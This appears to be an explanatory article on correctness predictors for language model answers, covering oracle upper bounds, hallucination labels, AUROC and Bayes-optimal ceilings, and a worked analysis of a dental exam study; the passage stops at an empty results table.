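# Oracle upper bounds in predicting which language model answers are wrong

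## Background: predicting wrong answers and scoring the prediction

A correctness predictor is a model or rule that estimates whether a language model's answer is right. It uses the question, the answer and sometimes traces of how the model arrived at the answer to produce a verdict or a risk score, without access to the answer key. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) follow the usual setup in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They collect a model's answers to questions with known solutions, mark each one right or wrong, then test whether a detector given only the question and the answer can reproduce the marks. A good enough predictor would let a system withhold doubtful answers or pass them to a stronger model or a human expert.

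Existing predictors miss many errors. To estimate how much better they could get, some researchers give the predictor a label that nobody would have in real use, such as whether the model's explanation actually contained falsehoods. They run the experiment with and without this "oracle label" and report the score with it as an upper bound.

### What the predictor normally sees

*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) separates methods that need a model's internal quantities from methods that use only its visible output. Many commercial models are offered through interfaces that hide the internals, so a method may have only the output to use.

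The simplest signal from output alone is agreement. A detector asks the model the same question several times and counts how often the same answer comes back. If the answers vary widely, the model is probably unsure. This method is weak on wrong answers that the model repeats every time, which Tan and colleagues call self-consistent errors. On these errors, the agreement-based detector they tested did about as badly as guessing, or worse. Another method is to ask the model how confident it is, though Wang and Zhang warn that the reply may reflect a learned style of talking.

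Token log probability requires a little more access to the model. A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each. The logarithm of that probability is 0 when the probability is 1 and becomes more negative as the probability falls. On a multiple-choice exam, the relevant token is the letter or number of the chosen option. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) recorded its log probability for four open models on the Spanish medical residency exam. The models were overconfident, with a mean confidence of 0.91 to 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.62 to 0.76, but their less confident answers were still wrong more often.

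Internal activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes text. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to use these numbers to tell right answers from wrong ones. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) cites work in which a simple linear rule separates true statements from false ones. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) needed only fifty labelled examples, in models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. It subtracted the average activation for incorrect answers from the average for correct ones, then scored each candidate answer along the resulting direction.

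The last common input comes from a second model. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, run the question and the finished answer through another model and measure how improbable the answer's tokens are under that model. This can catch confident errors, which don't show up in the first model's own probabilities, because models tend to make errors on different questions. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B made the same persistent error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B kept repeating a wrong answer.

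### Wrong answers and hallucinations

Many papers call this task hallucination detection, but Tan and colleagues avoid the name because "hallucination" means different things in different fields. The distinction between hallucinations and wrong answers matters especially in oracle experiments, where the oracle label often describes the explanation but the task is to predict whether the answer is wrong. An answer can be right despite a flawed explanation, or wrong despite a sound one.

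A question on the Spanish exam describes a former smoker with chronic lung disease whose fingertips have recently become clubbed, and asks for the most plausible cause. MedGemma-27B, a medically tuned open model, correctly chose lung carcinoma. But it ruled out pulmonary fibrosis by claiming that fibrosis does not usually occur with clubbing, when fibrosis is a classic cause of it. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues found that models rejected at least one wrong option for an unsound reason in 13% to 38% of their correct answers, depending on the model. These figures rely on a judge, a language model that labels another model's output, and the judge made some mistakes. Confidence was no lower on these answers than on soundly reasoned ones.

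The opposite case appears in a set of Swiss medical questions in *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Multilingual Medical Multiple-Choice Questions*. A boy cuts his index finger and can no longer bend its middle or end segment. Claude Sonnet 3.7 correctly explained that separate tendons bend the middle and end joints and that the function of both tendons must be impaired, but it then picked the option that names only the deep tendon. With English prompts, reviewers found that 9 of Claude's 13 errors and 5 of GPT-4o's 12 were of this type, with correct facts but a wrong conclusion.

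Those counts are small and come from older models, but newer models show something similar. *Performance and Hallucination Analysis of Large Language Models on European Anesthesiology Examinations* (Andrei, Giet and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Two examiners sorted the imperfect answers into hallucination (false, fabricated or unsupported medical claims, although the model had apparently understood the question) and confusion (a misreading of difficult wording, with otherwise coherent reasoning). On the 219 questions from the European diploma, confusion was more common than hallucination for every model, affecting 23% to 31% of questions compared with 14% to 20%. The examiners classified only imperfect answers, so they would have missed a case like the clubbed fingers.

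Researchers usually sort hallucinations by what the text conflicts with. In the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source document, and an extrinsic one adds content that nobody can verify against that source. In a logical hallucination, the response's own reasoning contradicts itself. *Predicting LLM Correctness in Prosthodontics Using Metadata and Hallucination Signals* (Susanto, Pranawiyana and colleagues, 2025) adapts the three types to a dental exam, using a short reference explanation as the source. It calls a hallucination logical when the explanation does not support the final answer. By that definition, the finger-tendon answer is a logical hallucination even though its anatomical facts are all correct.

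Whether an answer is labeled a hallucination depends on the source it is compared with, so the label means little unless its makers name that source. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) measures extrinsic hallucination against the model's training data. If a model whose training stopped in September 2023 is asked which city hosted the latest Summer Olympics and answers Tokyo, *HalluLens* treats the answer as out of date, not as a hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, a special case of error, and the Tokyo answer would seem to qualify. Conversely, a true statement missing from a one-paragraph reference is an extrinsic hallucination when compared with that paragraph, but not when compared with the facts.

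### Scoring a predictor on 100 answers

Suppose a language model answers 100 questions and gets 25 wrong. A predictor sorts the answers into three groups by their predicted risk of being wrong.

| Predicted risk | Right answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Medium | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| High | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| All | 75 | 25 | 100 |

Suppose the predictor calls the high-risk answers wrong and accepts the rest. Its accuracy is the share of its verdicts that are correct. Here it accepts 68 right answers and flags 13 wrong ones, so its accuracy is 81%. This differs from the language model's own accuracy, which stays at 75% whatever the predictor does.

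A predictor's accuracy has to be compared with the score from assuming that every answer is right. In this example, that baseline scores 75% without detecting any wrong answers, so a predictor with 81% accuracy is only 6 percentage points better. The baseline rises as the language model improves, and would be 95% if the model got 95 of the 100 questions right.

Precision and recall depend on which class counts as positive. Precision is the share of positive verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of actual positives that the predictor finds. With "right" as the positive class, the rule has a precision of 68 out of 80 (85%) and a recall of 68 out of 75 (91%). With "wrong" as the positive class, it has a precision of 13 out of 20 (65%) and a recall of 13 out of 25 (52%). The rule misses nearly half the errors, which is hard to see from the first pair of figures. With "right" as the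 positive class, the always-right baseline already has 75% precision and 100% recall, so any predictor that rejects even one right answer has lower recall than the baseline.

Coverage is the share of answers the system accepts, here 80%. Selective accuracy is the accuracy among accepted answers, here 68 out of 80, which is also the precision for "right". *FinExam-10K* (2026), a study of financial exam questions, cautions that selective accuracy is not end-to-end accuracy, because rejected questions are not counted in the denominator. In the example, the user receives 68 right answers. Without the predictor, the user would have received 75 right answers and all 25 wrong ones.

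A stricter rule also rejects the medium band:

| Rule | Accuracy | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 75% | 100% | 75% | 0% |
| Reject high risk | 81% | 80% | 85% | 52% |
| Reject high and medium risk | 73% | 60% | 90% | 76% |

The strict rule catches 19 of the 25 errors but is less accurate than accepting every answer, because it also rejects 21 good answers. Which rule is better depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a needless rejection, which these percentages don't measure.

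AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The example contains 25 × 75 = 1,875 pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The wrong answer has the higher risk score in 1,208 pairs and ties in 499, so the AUROC is (1,208 + 249.5) / 1,875, or about 0.78. The always-right rule gives every answer the same score, so every pair is a tie and its AUROC is exactly 0.5. Gorbett and Jana's second-model signal averaged 0.73 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, compared with 0.59 for the answering model's own uncertainty.

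A decent AUROC does not guarantee that rejecting answers will help. The Spanish exam gives three points for a right answer, deducts one for a wrong answer and gives none for a blank, so answering is worthwhile on average whenever the chance of being right exceeds one in four. Confidence ranked the models' answers with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.80, but Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues found no gain from leaving blanks in any of 32 pairings of a model with an exam year, because even the least confident tenth of answers was right 29% to 47% of the time. A hospital would set a very different cut-off, because one wrong recommendation can do far more harm than a referral to a doctor.

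AUROC also doesn't measure calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches actual success. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.8 are right. Either measure can change without the other. For example, MedGemma-27B had a calibration error 0.026 lower than the general model it was built on, but practically the same AUROC.

### Running the test with an oracle

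In this literature, an oracle stands in for perfect information and is used for measurement. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) uses one that always picks the best of several model predictions, and describes it as a way to find an upper bound on performance, without suggesting that it could be deployed. The oracle condition is the run that includes the oracle label, and the realistic condition is the run with only the inputs available in use.

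The main reason to calculate an oracle upper bound is to learn whether even a perfect detector for false explanations would help, before spending money on the expert labels and engineering needed to build one. The practice is older than language models. In slides for a Stanford course on machine learning, Andrew Ng takes a face recognition system with an accuracy of 85% and replaces its components, one after another, with the true output. Perfect background removal raises accuracy only to 85.1%, so spending months on improving it is probably not worthwhile. Adding perfect face detection as well raises accuracy to 91%.

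Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, paid crowdworkers to correct the output of each component of an image captioning system by hand. Fixing the part that ranks finished captions improved the captions by 27%, and fixing the part that recognises objects, which the designers had expected to help most, improved them by 18%. Correcting one component does not always improve the whole system, and some corrections made the captions worse. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, workers removed a wrong word from the list of detected objects, and the next component, which gave a low probability to a bear wearing glasses, produced a caption about a person instead.

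Published counts allow a rough version of the test for explanations and answers. *Performance of ChatGPT-4 on Taiwanese Traditional Chinese Medicine Licensing Examinations* (Tseng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports 209 right answers and 267 wrong ones. A reviewer found incorrect explanations behind 69 of the right answers and correct explanations behind 46 of the wrong ones. Suppose a predictor had the reviewer's judgements and called an answer wrong whenever its explanation was incorrect. It would be correct on 140 right answers and 221 wrong ones, or 361 out of 476 (76%). Calling every answer wrong would score 56%, so the reviewer's judgements would be useful, but about one prediction in four would still be mistaken even without any detector error. GPT-4 is an old model, and a newer one would give different counts.

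The Spanish study uses a different kind of oracle, an outcome oracle, which submits every correct answer and leaves the rest blank, so it is a perfect predictor by construction. For Gemma-3-27B, this raises the net score from 67.7 to 75.8 points per 100 questions. The 8.1-point gain measures the points the model loses to its errors under the exam's rules. It does not show whether checking the model's explanations would have found those errors.

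## Deciding what the oracle is allowed to know

The answer key on the Spanish exam and the reviewer's judgements on the Taiwanese exam both served as oracles, but they give a predictor very different information. An experimenter has to choose that information before running the test, because an upper bound means little until it is clear which predictors it applies to. Researchers use "upper bound" for the best performance possible in three different cases: when the predictor is told which answers are right, when it is told which explanations contain hallucinations, and when it makes the best possible use of the inputs available in practice.

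### Three ceilings

An outcome oracle has the correctness label of each answer. Dhillon, Pandeva and colleagues (2026), in *E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs*, write it as a function that equals 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. Any score that increases with this function separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, so the outcome oracle has an accuracy of 100% and an AUROC of 1 for every exam and language model. In practice, Dhillon and colleagues train a classifier to estimate this function.

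Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, use an outcome oracle to draw the best possible trade-off between coverage and selective accuracy. This helps in judging detectors, unlike an oracle score that is always perfect. If the model answers a share *a* of the questions correctly and the system accepts a share *c* of the answers, perfect ordering gives a selective accuracy of 100% when *c* is no larger than *a*, and *a*/*c* when it is larger. In the earlier example with 75 right answers out of 100, a system that accepts 80 answers could reach at most 75/80, or about 94%. The predictor in that example reached 85%.

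This curve depends only on the model's accuracy, so it is the same whether the model's errors are easy to spot or look exactly like its right answers. Rabanser and Papernot therefore split the gap between a real system and the curve into several parts. One part, Bayes noise, is uncertainty that no ranking of the answers could remove.

Hallucination labels give the predictor less information. On the dental exam, Susanto and colleagues normally gave their predictor the log probability of the answer token and how often the model repeated its most common answer in five attempts. In the oracle condition, they added the actual hallucination labels and described the result as the predictor's upper-bound performance. Even flawless labels can miss wrong answers with sound explanations. How many they miss depends on the exam and the model, so this ceiling is worth measuring.

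The signal ceiling involves no privileged knowledge. Write z for everything the predictor receives in real use, and r(z) for the chance that the answer is wrong given z. The signal ceiling is the performance of a predictor that knows r(z) exactly. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Srey, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses 1 − r(z), the chance that the answer is right, as the ideal confidence score, because no other function of z does better under a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities. In practice r(z) is unknown, so researchers have to estimate the ceiling, for example by training a neural network on the inputs, as in *Verify when Uncertain* (Xue, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025).

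The signal ceiling cannot exceed the outcome oracle's score, and a trained predictor can fall well below both. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026) prove the same ordering in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* for systems that choose which language model answers a question.

### Calculating the best possible score

Consider all the answers that share the same inputs z. If the predictor calls them wrong, it is correct with probability r, and if it calls them right, it is correct with probability 1 − r. The best verdict is the one with the larger probability. Averaging over all questions gives

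best accuracy = E[max(r, 1 − r)]

where E means the average. The remainder up to 100% is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any rule can reach from those inputs. As Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, point out, knowing the optimum makes it possible to tell a poor model from a hard task.

The formula for AUROC takes one more step. Draw two answers independently, with inputs z and z' and error chances r and r'. AUROC concerns only the draws in which one answer is wrong and the other is right. If the overall error rate is π, that happens with probability 2π(1 − π). The predictor has to give one of the two answers the higher risk score. If it chooses the first, it is correct when the first is wrong and the second is right, which has probability r(1 − r'). If it chooses the second, the probability is r'(1 − r). The difference between these two products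 is simply r − r', so the best policy is to rank answers by r, and

best AUROC = E[max(r(1 − r'), r'(1 − r))] / (2π(1 − π)).

If r and r' are equal, the two products are also equal, and the formula gives half credit for the tie, as AUROC requires. Ushio and colleagues prove the formula in full. *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* contains a stronger result about the ROC curve, which plots the share of errors caught against the share of right answers wrongly flagged, for every cut-off. No other score gives a higher curve at any point than the true probability does, so the same ordering is best whether a user wants to flag a few answers or most of them.

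Suppose a language model answers 300 questions. It always gets 100 right, always gets another 100 wrong, and gets each of the remaining 100 right half the time. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026) defines this kind of probability for a single question as the chance that an answer sampled from the model is correct. A perfect question-level predictor is given that chance for every question, but not the sampled answer. It predicts whether the answer is correct with 100% accuracy on the first two groups and 50% on the third, or 83.3% overall.

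On average, the model gives 150 wrong answers and 150 right ones, which makes 22,500 pairs for computing AUROC. The 100 wrong answers to hopeless questions rank above all 150 right answers, which gives 15,000 correctly ordered pairs. The 50 wrong answers to coin-toss questions rank above the 100 right answers to easy questions, which adds 5,000. They tie with the 50 right answers to coin-toss questions, and each of those 2,500 ties counts as half a pair, which adds 1,250. The total is 21,250 out of 22,500, an AUROC of 0.944.

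The predictor in this example makes no mistakes about the questions, but it falls short of 100% because the language model's answers vary. If the system accepts half of the answers, Rabanser and Papernot's curve allows a selective accuracy of 100%. The perfect question-level predictor would accept the 100 easy questions and 50 of the coin-toss ones, and 125 of those 150 answers would be right, or 83.3%. Training a better question-level predictor could not close that gap.

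A hallucination label can help with the coin-toss questions, because it describes the particular answer. Suppose 80% of the wrong answers to those questions have a hallucination in their explanations, compared with 20% of the right ones. The predictor can then be correct on 80% of these answers instead of 50%.

| What the predictor knows | Best accuracy | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Only the overall error rate | 50% | 0.5 |
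| The chance of error for each question | 83.3% | 0.944 |
| That chance and the hallucination label | 93.3% | 0.978 |
| Whether each answer is right | 100% | 1 |

The label raises accuracy by 10 percentage points but AUROC by only 0.034. Most pairs that AUROC counts involve an easy or a hopeless question, and the predictor had already ordered those pairs correctly.

Real question-level predictors exist. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded the activations of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters after the models had read a question but before they wrote anything. Linear probes trained on trivia questions predicted from these activations whether the answer would be right. The probes also worked on other sets of knowledge questions, and did better than asking the models for their confidence.

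*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that similar linear probes on two small mathematics models reached AUROCs of 0.837 and 0.827 on the MATH benchmark when the models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Greedy decoding should produce the same answer each time a question is asked, so r is 0 or 1 for every question and the question-level ceiling is an AUROC of 1. Random variation in the answers therefore can't explain why these probes fell short. Either the activations they used don't contain enough information, or the probes failed to extract it.

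### When the inputs already determine the answer

The formulas allow the predictor to be any function of z, including a table of memorised answers. Srey and colleagues treat correctness as a fixed function of the question and the response, which is reasonable for an exam with one right option per question. But if the predictor reads the whole question and the whole answer, r is then always 0 or 1, and the signal ceiling is perfect accuracy. In principle, the predictor can grade any answer from that text if it knows the subject well enough.

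The signal ceiling is most useful for inputs that omit some information. Suppose z contains only an agreement count and a log probability. A self-consistent error can have the same two values as a right answer, and no function of those values can tell the two answers apart. The ceiling is then below 100%, however much computing power the predictor has.

For richer inputs, it makes more sense to ask what a particular kind of predictor could achieve. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) fix a family of allowed predictors, such as linear rules or a certain type of neural network, and measure how much an input helps the best predictor in that family. Ordinary information theory instead assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, for whom an encrypted message contains as much information as the plain text. With their measure,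 decrypting a message can add usable information, because the encrypted version is almost worthless to a reader who cannot break the code. A ceiling defined this way applies only to the chosen family, so a later, more capable predictor may exceed it.

### Features computed from the same inputs

A feature t computed from a correctness predictor's existing data z cannot improve on the best rule based on z, although computing such features is a common way to improve predictors. Any rule that uses t can be applied to z by computing t first, so the best rule based on z is at least as good as the best rule based on t. Using t alongside z does not help either, because the chance of error given both is the same as the chance given z alone. Turgeman and Tirer (2025) give a proof for two-class problems, such as right and wrong, in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* Their proof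 also covers features that include random noise, provided that the noise is unrelated to the outcome.

Processing can lower the ceiling, though, and the loss does not always show up in accuracy. In the example with 300 questions, suppose a feature marks each question only as easy or not easy. The model gets three quarters of the 200 questions marked not easy wrong. Predicting that all of those answers are wrong and all the easy ones are right gives an accuracy of 83.3%, the same as before. But the AUROC falls from 0.944 to 0.833, because the predictor can no longer rank hopeless questions above coin-toss ones.

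Susanto and colleagues directly tested derived features. They trained two models to predict hallucinations from the agreement count and the log probability, then gave the predictions to the correctness predictor along with the two original numbers. For a new question, the predicted hallucination depends only on those numbers, so it could not raise the upper bound set by those numbers. They saw small improvements in some conditions and none in others, and attributed the improvements to noise.

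An improvement in such a test can be real, because predictors in practice perform below the ceiling. Turgeman and Tirer studied a simple classifier that estimates the average of each class from training examples and assigns a new case to the nearest average. It becomes optimal with unlimited data, but they prove that for any finite training set, some processing step makes it more accurate. Their step keeps the difference between the two class averages and discards other dimensions, which contain only noise. This adds no information, but it leaves the classifier with fewer irrelevant numbers to estimate.

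Srey and colleagues give an example with language models. They trained a small network to convert existing uncertainty scores into probabilities of being right. For Qwen-3-4B on PopQA, a set of questions about little-known people and things, the model's probability for its whole answer had an AUROC of 0.33. That is worse than guessing, because the answers with higher probability were more often wrong. After the conversion, the AUROC was 0.69. The score had already contained the information but ranked the answers in the wrong order. For another model, Ministral-3-8B, the same score had an AUROC of 0.87 on the same questions, and the conversion did not change it. A conversion that keeps the answers in the same order cannot change AUROC.

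They also prove that no conversion can move a score's AUROC further from 0.5 than the square root of I / (2π(1 − π)). Here π is the fraction of answers that are wrong, and I is the mutual information between the score and correctness, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. For example, if a model gets 25% of its answers wrong, there are roughly 0.56 units of uncertainty (in natural-logarithm units) about whether an answer is right. A score that removes 0.01 of those units cannot have an AUROC above about 0.66, so the predictor needs another input to do better.

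An input from a different part of the system may still add no new information. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) compares probes on a model's internal states with ten simple features of its visible answer, including length and format. For a 4-billion-parameter model under strict grading, the visible features had an AUROC of 0.947 and the probe 0.818. Combining the two did no better than the visible features alone. The models in the study often failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which are visible in the text.

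### When a hallucination label gives a true bound

The true hallucination labels in an oracle condition stand in for a detector that someone might build later. A predictor given these labels is guaranteed to do at least as well as one given the detector's imperfect labels only if a further assumption holds.

Let h be the true label and ĥ the detector's estimate. The condition is that once z and h are known, ĥ gives no further evidence about whether the answer is wrong. A predictor with z and ĥ can do no better than the best one with z, ĥ and h, because extra inputs never lower the best achievable performance. If the condition holds, a predictor with all three can do no better than the best one with z and h, because ĥ adds nothing. If the condition fails, this second step fails too, and the true labels no longer set an upper limit.

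Researchers have studied this extra evidence, which they call leakage, in concept bottleneck models. These models first estimate concepts that people understand, such as whether a bird has black wings, and then use the estimates to predict an outcome, such as the species. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information that the estimated concept provides about the outcome once the true concept is known. Leaving z aside, a value of zero corresponds to the condition above. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which an estimate leaks only when it contains more information about the outcome than the true concept does. A noisy estimate can contain some extra evidence without meeting this definition.

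Estimated probabilities can reveal much more than the true labels do. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to estimate whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, using a set of images that contained neither. The true labels were therefore "no" for every image and could not help predict anything else. A second network then used the estimated probabilities to predict whether the digit was odd or even. It was right 69% of the time, compared with the 50% possible from the true labels. The estimated probability of a 4 depends on the digit's shape, which is also evidence about whether the digit is odd.

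In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues labelled only two of three independent yes-or-no facts, and the outcome was positive when at least two of the three were true. If both labelled facts are true, the outcome must be positive, and if both are false, it must be negative. In the remaining half of cases, it depends on the third fact and is equally likely to be positive or negative. The formula for the best AUROC gives 0.875, which is exactly what a network trained on the two true labels achieved. A model that used its own estimates of the same two facts reached 0.999. Its two stages had been trained together, which rewarded estimates of the two labelled facts that also carried evidence about the third.

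A hallucination detector could exceed its supposed bound in the same way. Suppose the detector is a strong language model that takes the question, explanation and answer, and outputs a probability that the explanation contains a hallucination. While checking the explanation, it may work out the right answer itself, and may then output a higher probability whenever the final answer is wrong, even if every statement in the explanation is true. In that case the higher probability is a mistake about hallucination, but it helps predict which answers are wrong.

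In the 300-question example, suppose a second model answers 90% of the coin-toss questions correctly, and the system flags every answer that disagrees with it. The system's verdict is right whenever the second model is right, so it is correct on at least 90% of those questions. If it treats the easy and hopeless questions as before, its overall accuracy is at least 96.7%, higher than the 93.3% possible with true hallucination labels. Looking up the answer in a reliable textbook would have a similar effect. Even a weaker second model can provide new evidence. Xue and colleagues found that adding one raised their estimated ceiling for agreement signals.

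This condition is in some tension with the rule about derived features. A detector that computes its labels from z alone always satisfies the condition, but it cannot raise the signal ceiling. To raise the ceiling, a detector has to use evidence outside z, and some of that evidence may bear directly on the answer. The oracle result is a strict bound for a narrower kind of detector, such as a reviewer who checks each statement against a reference without seeing the question or the chosen option, and whose occasional errors are unrelated to whether the answer is right.

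The reported number can also be too low because the researchers trained a predictor on a limited set of questions. In one of Susanto and colleagues' conditions, GPT-4o explained its reasoning before answering, and the predictor was 78.57% accurate with true hallucination rates but 80.61% accurate with predicted labels. True labels cannot lower the ceiling, since a predictor need not use them, so the lower score must come from the training method or from chance. The oracle condition therefore gives only an estimate of the ceiling, even when the labels are perfect.

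### Matching the oracle to the decision

An outcome oracle is the right choice for deciding whether wrong answers do enough harm to justify any predictor. It requires only an answer key and a rule for valuing errors, rejections and right answers. If a hospital would send rejected answers to a doctor, the calculation should include the doctor's time. A small gain from this oracle is reason enough to abandon the project, since every real predictor would gain less.

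Researchers need true hallucination labels to decide whether a hallucination detector is worth building. If the labels barely improve predictions of which answers are wrong, a detector that outputs only a verdict on the explanation is probably not worth building. If the labels help a lot, it is still unclear whether anyone can build a detector accurate enough to achieve much of that improvement.

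A team that already collects agreement counts and log probabilities can judge whether a better formula would catch more errors by estimating the signal ceiling of those inputs, which is the best any predictor could do with them. If its current predictor is already close to that ceiling, the team should look for another input. Hallucination labels are irrelevant to this decision.

If the team plans to consult a stronger model or search a textbook, it should count that model's answer or the retrieved text as part of z and estimate the ceiling again, because neither the hallucination labels nor the ceiling of the old inputs limits the result. Often it will be easier to run the complete system on a few hundred questions with known answers and count the errors it catches.

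## A worked case: a dental exam with 98 questions

Susanto and colleagues posted their dental exam study in December 2025, with enough percentages to work out how many answers the correctness predictor judged correctly with and without the true hallucination labels. These counts show how much the labels helped and how much of that benefit could be chance.

### The exam, the models and the predictor

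The questions come from the 2025 National Prosthodontics Resident Exam, for dentists who are specialising in replacing missing or damaged teeth. Susanto and colleagues kept 98 of the exam's 150 multiple-choice questions, removing those with images and those that cited a book as their source. They excluded the latter because it was hard to extract a reference explanation from a book.

The study tested two OpenAI models: GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, and OSS-120B, an open model trained to reason before it answers. Each model answered every question five times with each of three prompts, which asked for only an answer, an answer followed by an explanation, or an explanation followed by an answer. The most common of the five answers counted as final. The models got between 71 and 75 questions right, depending on the prompt, so each predictor had only 23 to 27 wrong answers to find.

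In the study, "metadata" means the predictor's two usual inputs, the agreement count (or "consistency") and the log probability of the answer token. Gemini 2.5 Flash assigned the three hallucination labels (intrinsic, extrinsic and logical) by comparing each explanation with a short reference paragraph. Its input also included the option the model had chosen.

The judge divided extrinsic hallucinations into harmful ones, which were essential to the model's argument, and benign ones. In Susanto and colleagues' example of a benign one, a model correctly described a way of arranging denture teeth and added that it makes the contact between teeth more balanced and efficient. The reference paragraph did not mention this but said that the arrangement improves stability. The predictor treated benign hallucinations as if there were no hallucination.

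The true labels came in two forms. The rate is the share of the five explanations that contain a given type of hallucination, and the majority label records whether at least three of the five contain it.

Susanto and colleagues used leave-one-out cross-validation because a separate test set would have left very few questions for training. They trained the predictor on 97 questions, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for all 98. They do not name the learning algorithm.

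### Metadata only

With the explanation first, OSS-120B got 71 questions right and 27 wrong. The predictor had a recall of 90.14%, with "right" as the positive class, so it accepted 64 of the 71 right answers and flagged the other 7 as wrong. Its precision was 83.12%, so it accepted 64 / 0.8312 ≈ 77 answers in total, including 13 wrong ones. It flagged the other 14 wrong answers, so 64 + 14 = 78 of its 98 predictions were correct, which matches the reported accuracy of 79.59%.

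The same calculation gives whole numbers for every condition in the study. The second column below is also the always-right baseline's score.

| Model and prompt | Right answers | Correct verdicts | Wrong answers caught | Right answers flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answer only | 73 | 77 | 6 of 25 | 2 | 0.573 |
| GPT-4o, answer first | 75 | 73 | 1 of 23 | 3 | 0.484 |
| GPT-4o, explanation first | 73 | 78 | 8 of 25 | 3 | 0.822 |
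| OSS-120B, answer only | 72 | 76 | 11 of 26 | 7 | 0.643 |
| OSS-120B, answer first | 72 | 77 | 10 of 26 | 5 | 0.591 |
| OSS-120B, explanation first | 71 | 78 | 14 of 27 | 7 | 0.736 |

The largest reported improvement over the baseline, 7.14 percentage points, is seven of the 98 questions. The worst result was for GPT-4o with the answer first, where the predictor caught one wrong answer but also flagged three right ones, so it did slightly worse than the baseline.

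Susanto and colleagues conclude that metadata is more informative when the model explains before answering. For GPT-4o, the AUROC supports this much more strongly than the accuracy does, since asking for an explanation first produced only one more correct verdict than asking for the answer alone. OSS-120B was so confident that its log probabilities were usually close to 0, and they had almost no correlation with correctness unless the explanation came first.

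### Adding predicted hallucination labels

Susanto and colleagues predicted hallucinations from the metadata, using a classifier for whether each type was present and a second model for its rate. The table compares the classifier with a baseline that always chooses the more common label. R² is the share of the variation in hallucination rates that the second model explained. An R² of 0 means the model did no better than predicting the average rate for every question, and a negative R² means it did worse.

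| Model and prompt | Hallucination type | Baseline accuracy | Classifier accuracy | Classifier precision | R² for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answer first | Extrinsic | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| | Intrinsic | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| | Logical | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o, explanation first | Extrinsic | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| | Intrinsic | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
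| | Logical | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| OSS-120B, answer first | Extrinsic | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| | Intrinsic | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| | Logical | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| OSS-120B, explanation first | Extrinsic | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| | Intrinsic | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| | Logical | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.00 | −0.05 |

In eight of the twelve rows the precision is zero, so the classifier correctly identified no hallucinations. Susanto and colleagues conclude that metadata does not predict hallucination in their setup, but add that the rarity of some types may be hiding a signal.

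The classifier did best on OSS-120B with the explanation first. Judging from the rounded figures, it found 21 of 45 questions with an intrinsic hallucination, with 8 false alarms, and 14 of 30 with a harmful extrinsic one, with 7 false alarms. But adding these predictions to the correctness predictor did not change its results. It still made 78 correct verdicts, caught 14 wrong answers and flagged 7 right ones. This fits the rule that features computed from existing inputs add no information.

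The predicted labels added one correct verdict in each of two other cases, GPT-4o with the explanation first and OSS-120B with the answer first. GPT-4o with the answer first gained the most, going from 73 correct verdicts to 76 with predicted rates and 77 with predicted yes-or-no labels. This is odd, because the classifier had found no hallucinations there. Susanto and colleagues attribute the gain to random noise and the weak starting score.

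### Adding the actual labels

The predictor did much better with the judge's actual labels:

| Model and prompt | Form of label | Correct verdicts | Wrong answers caught | Right answers flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
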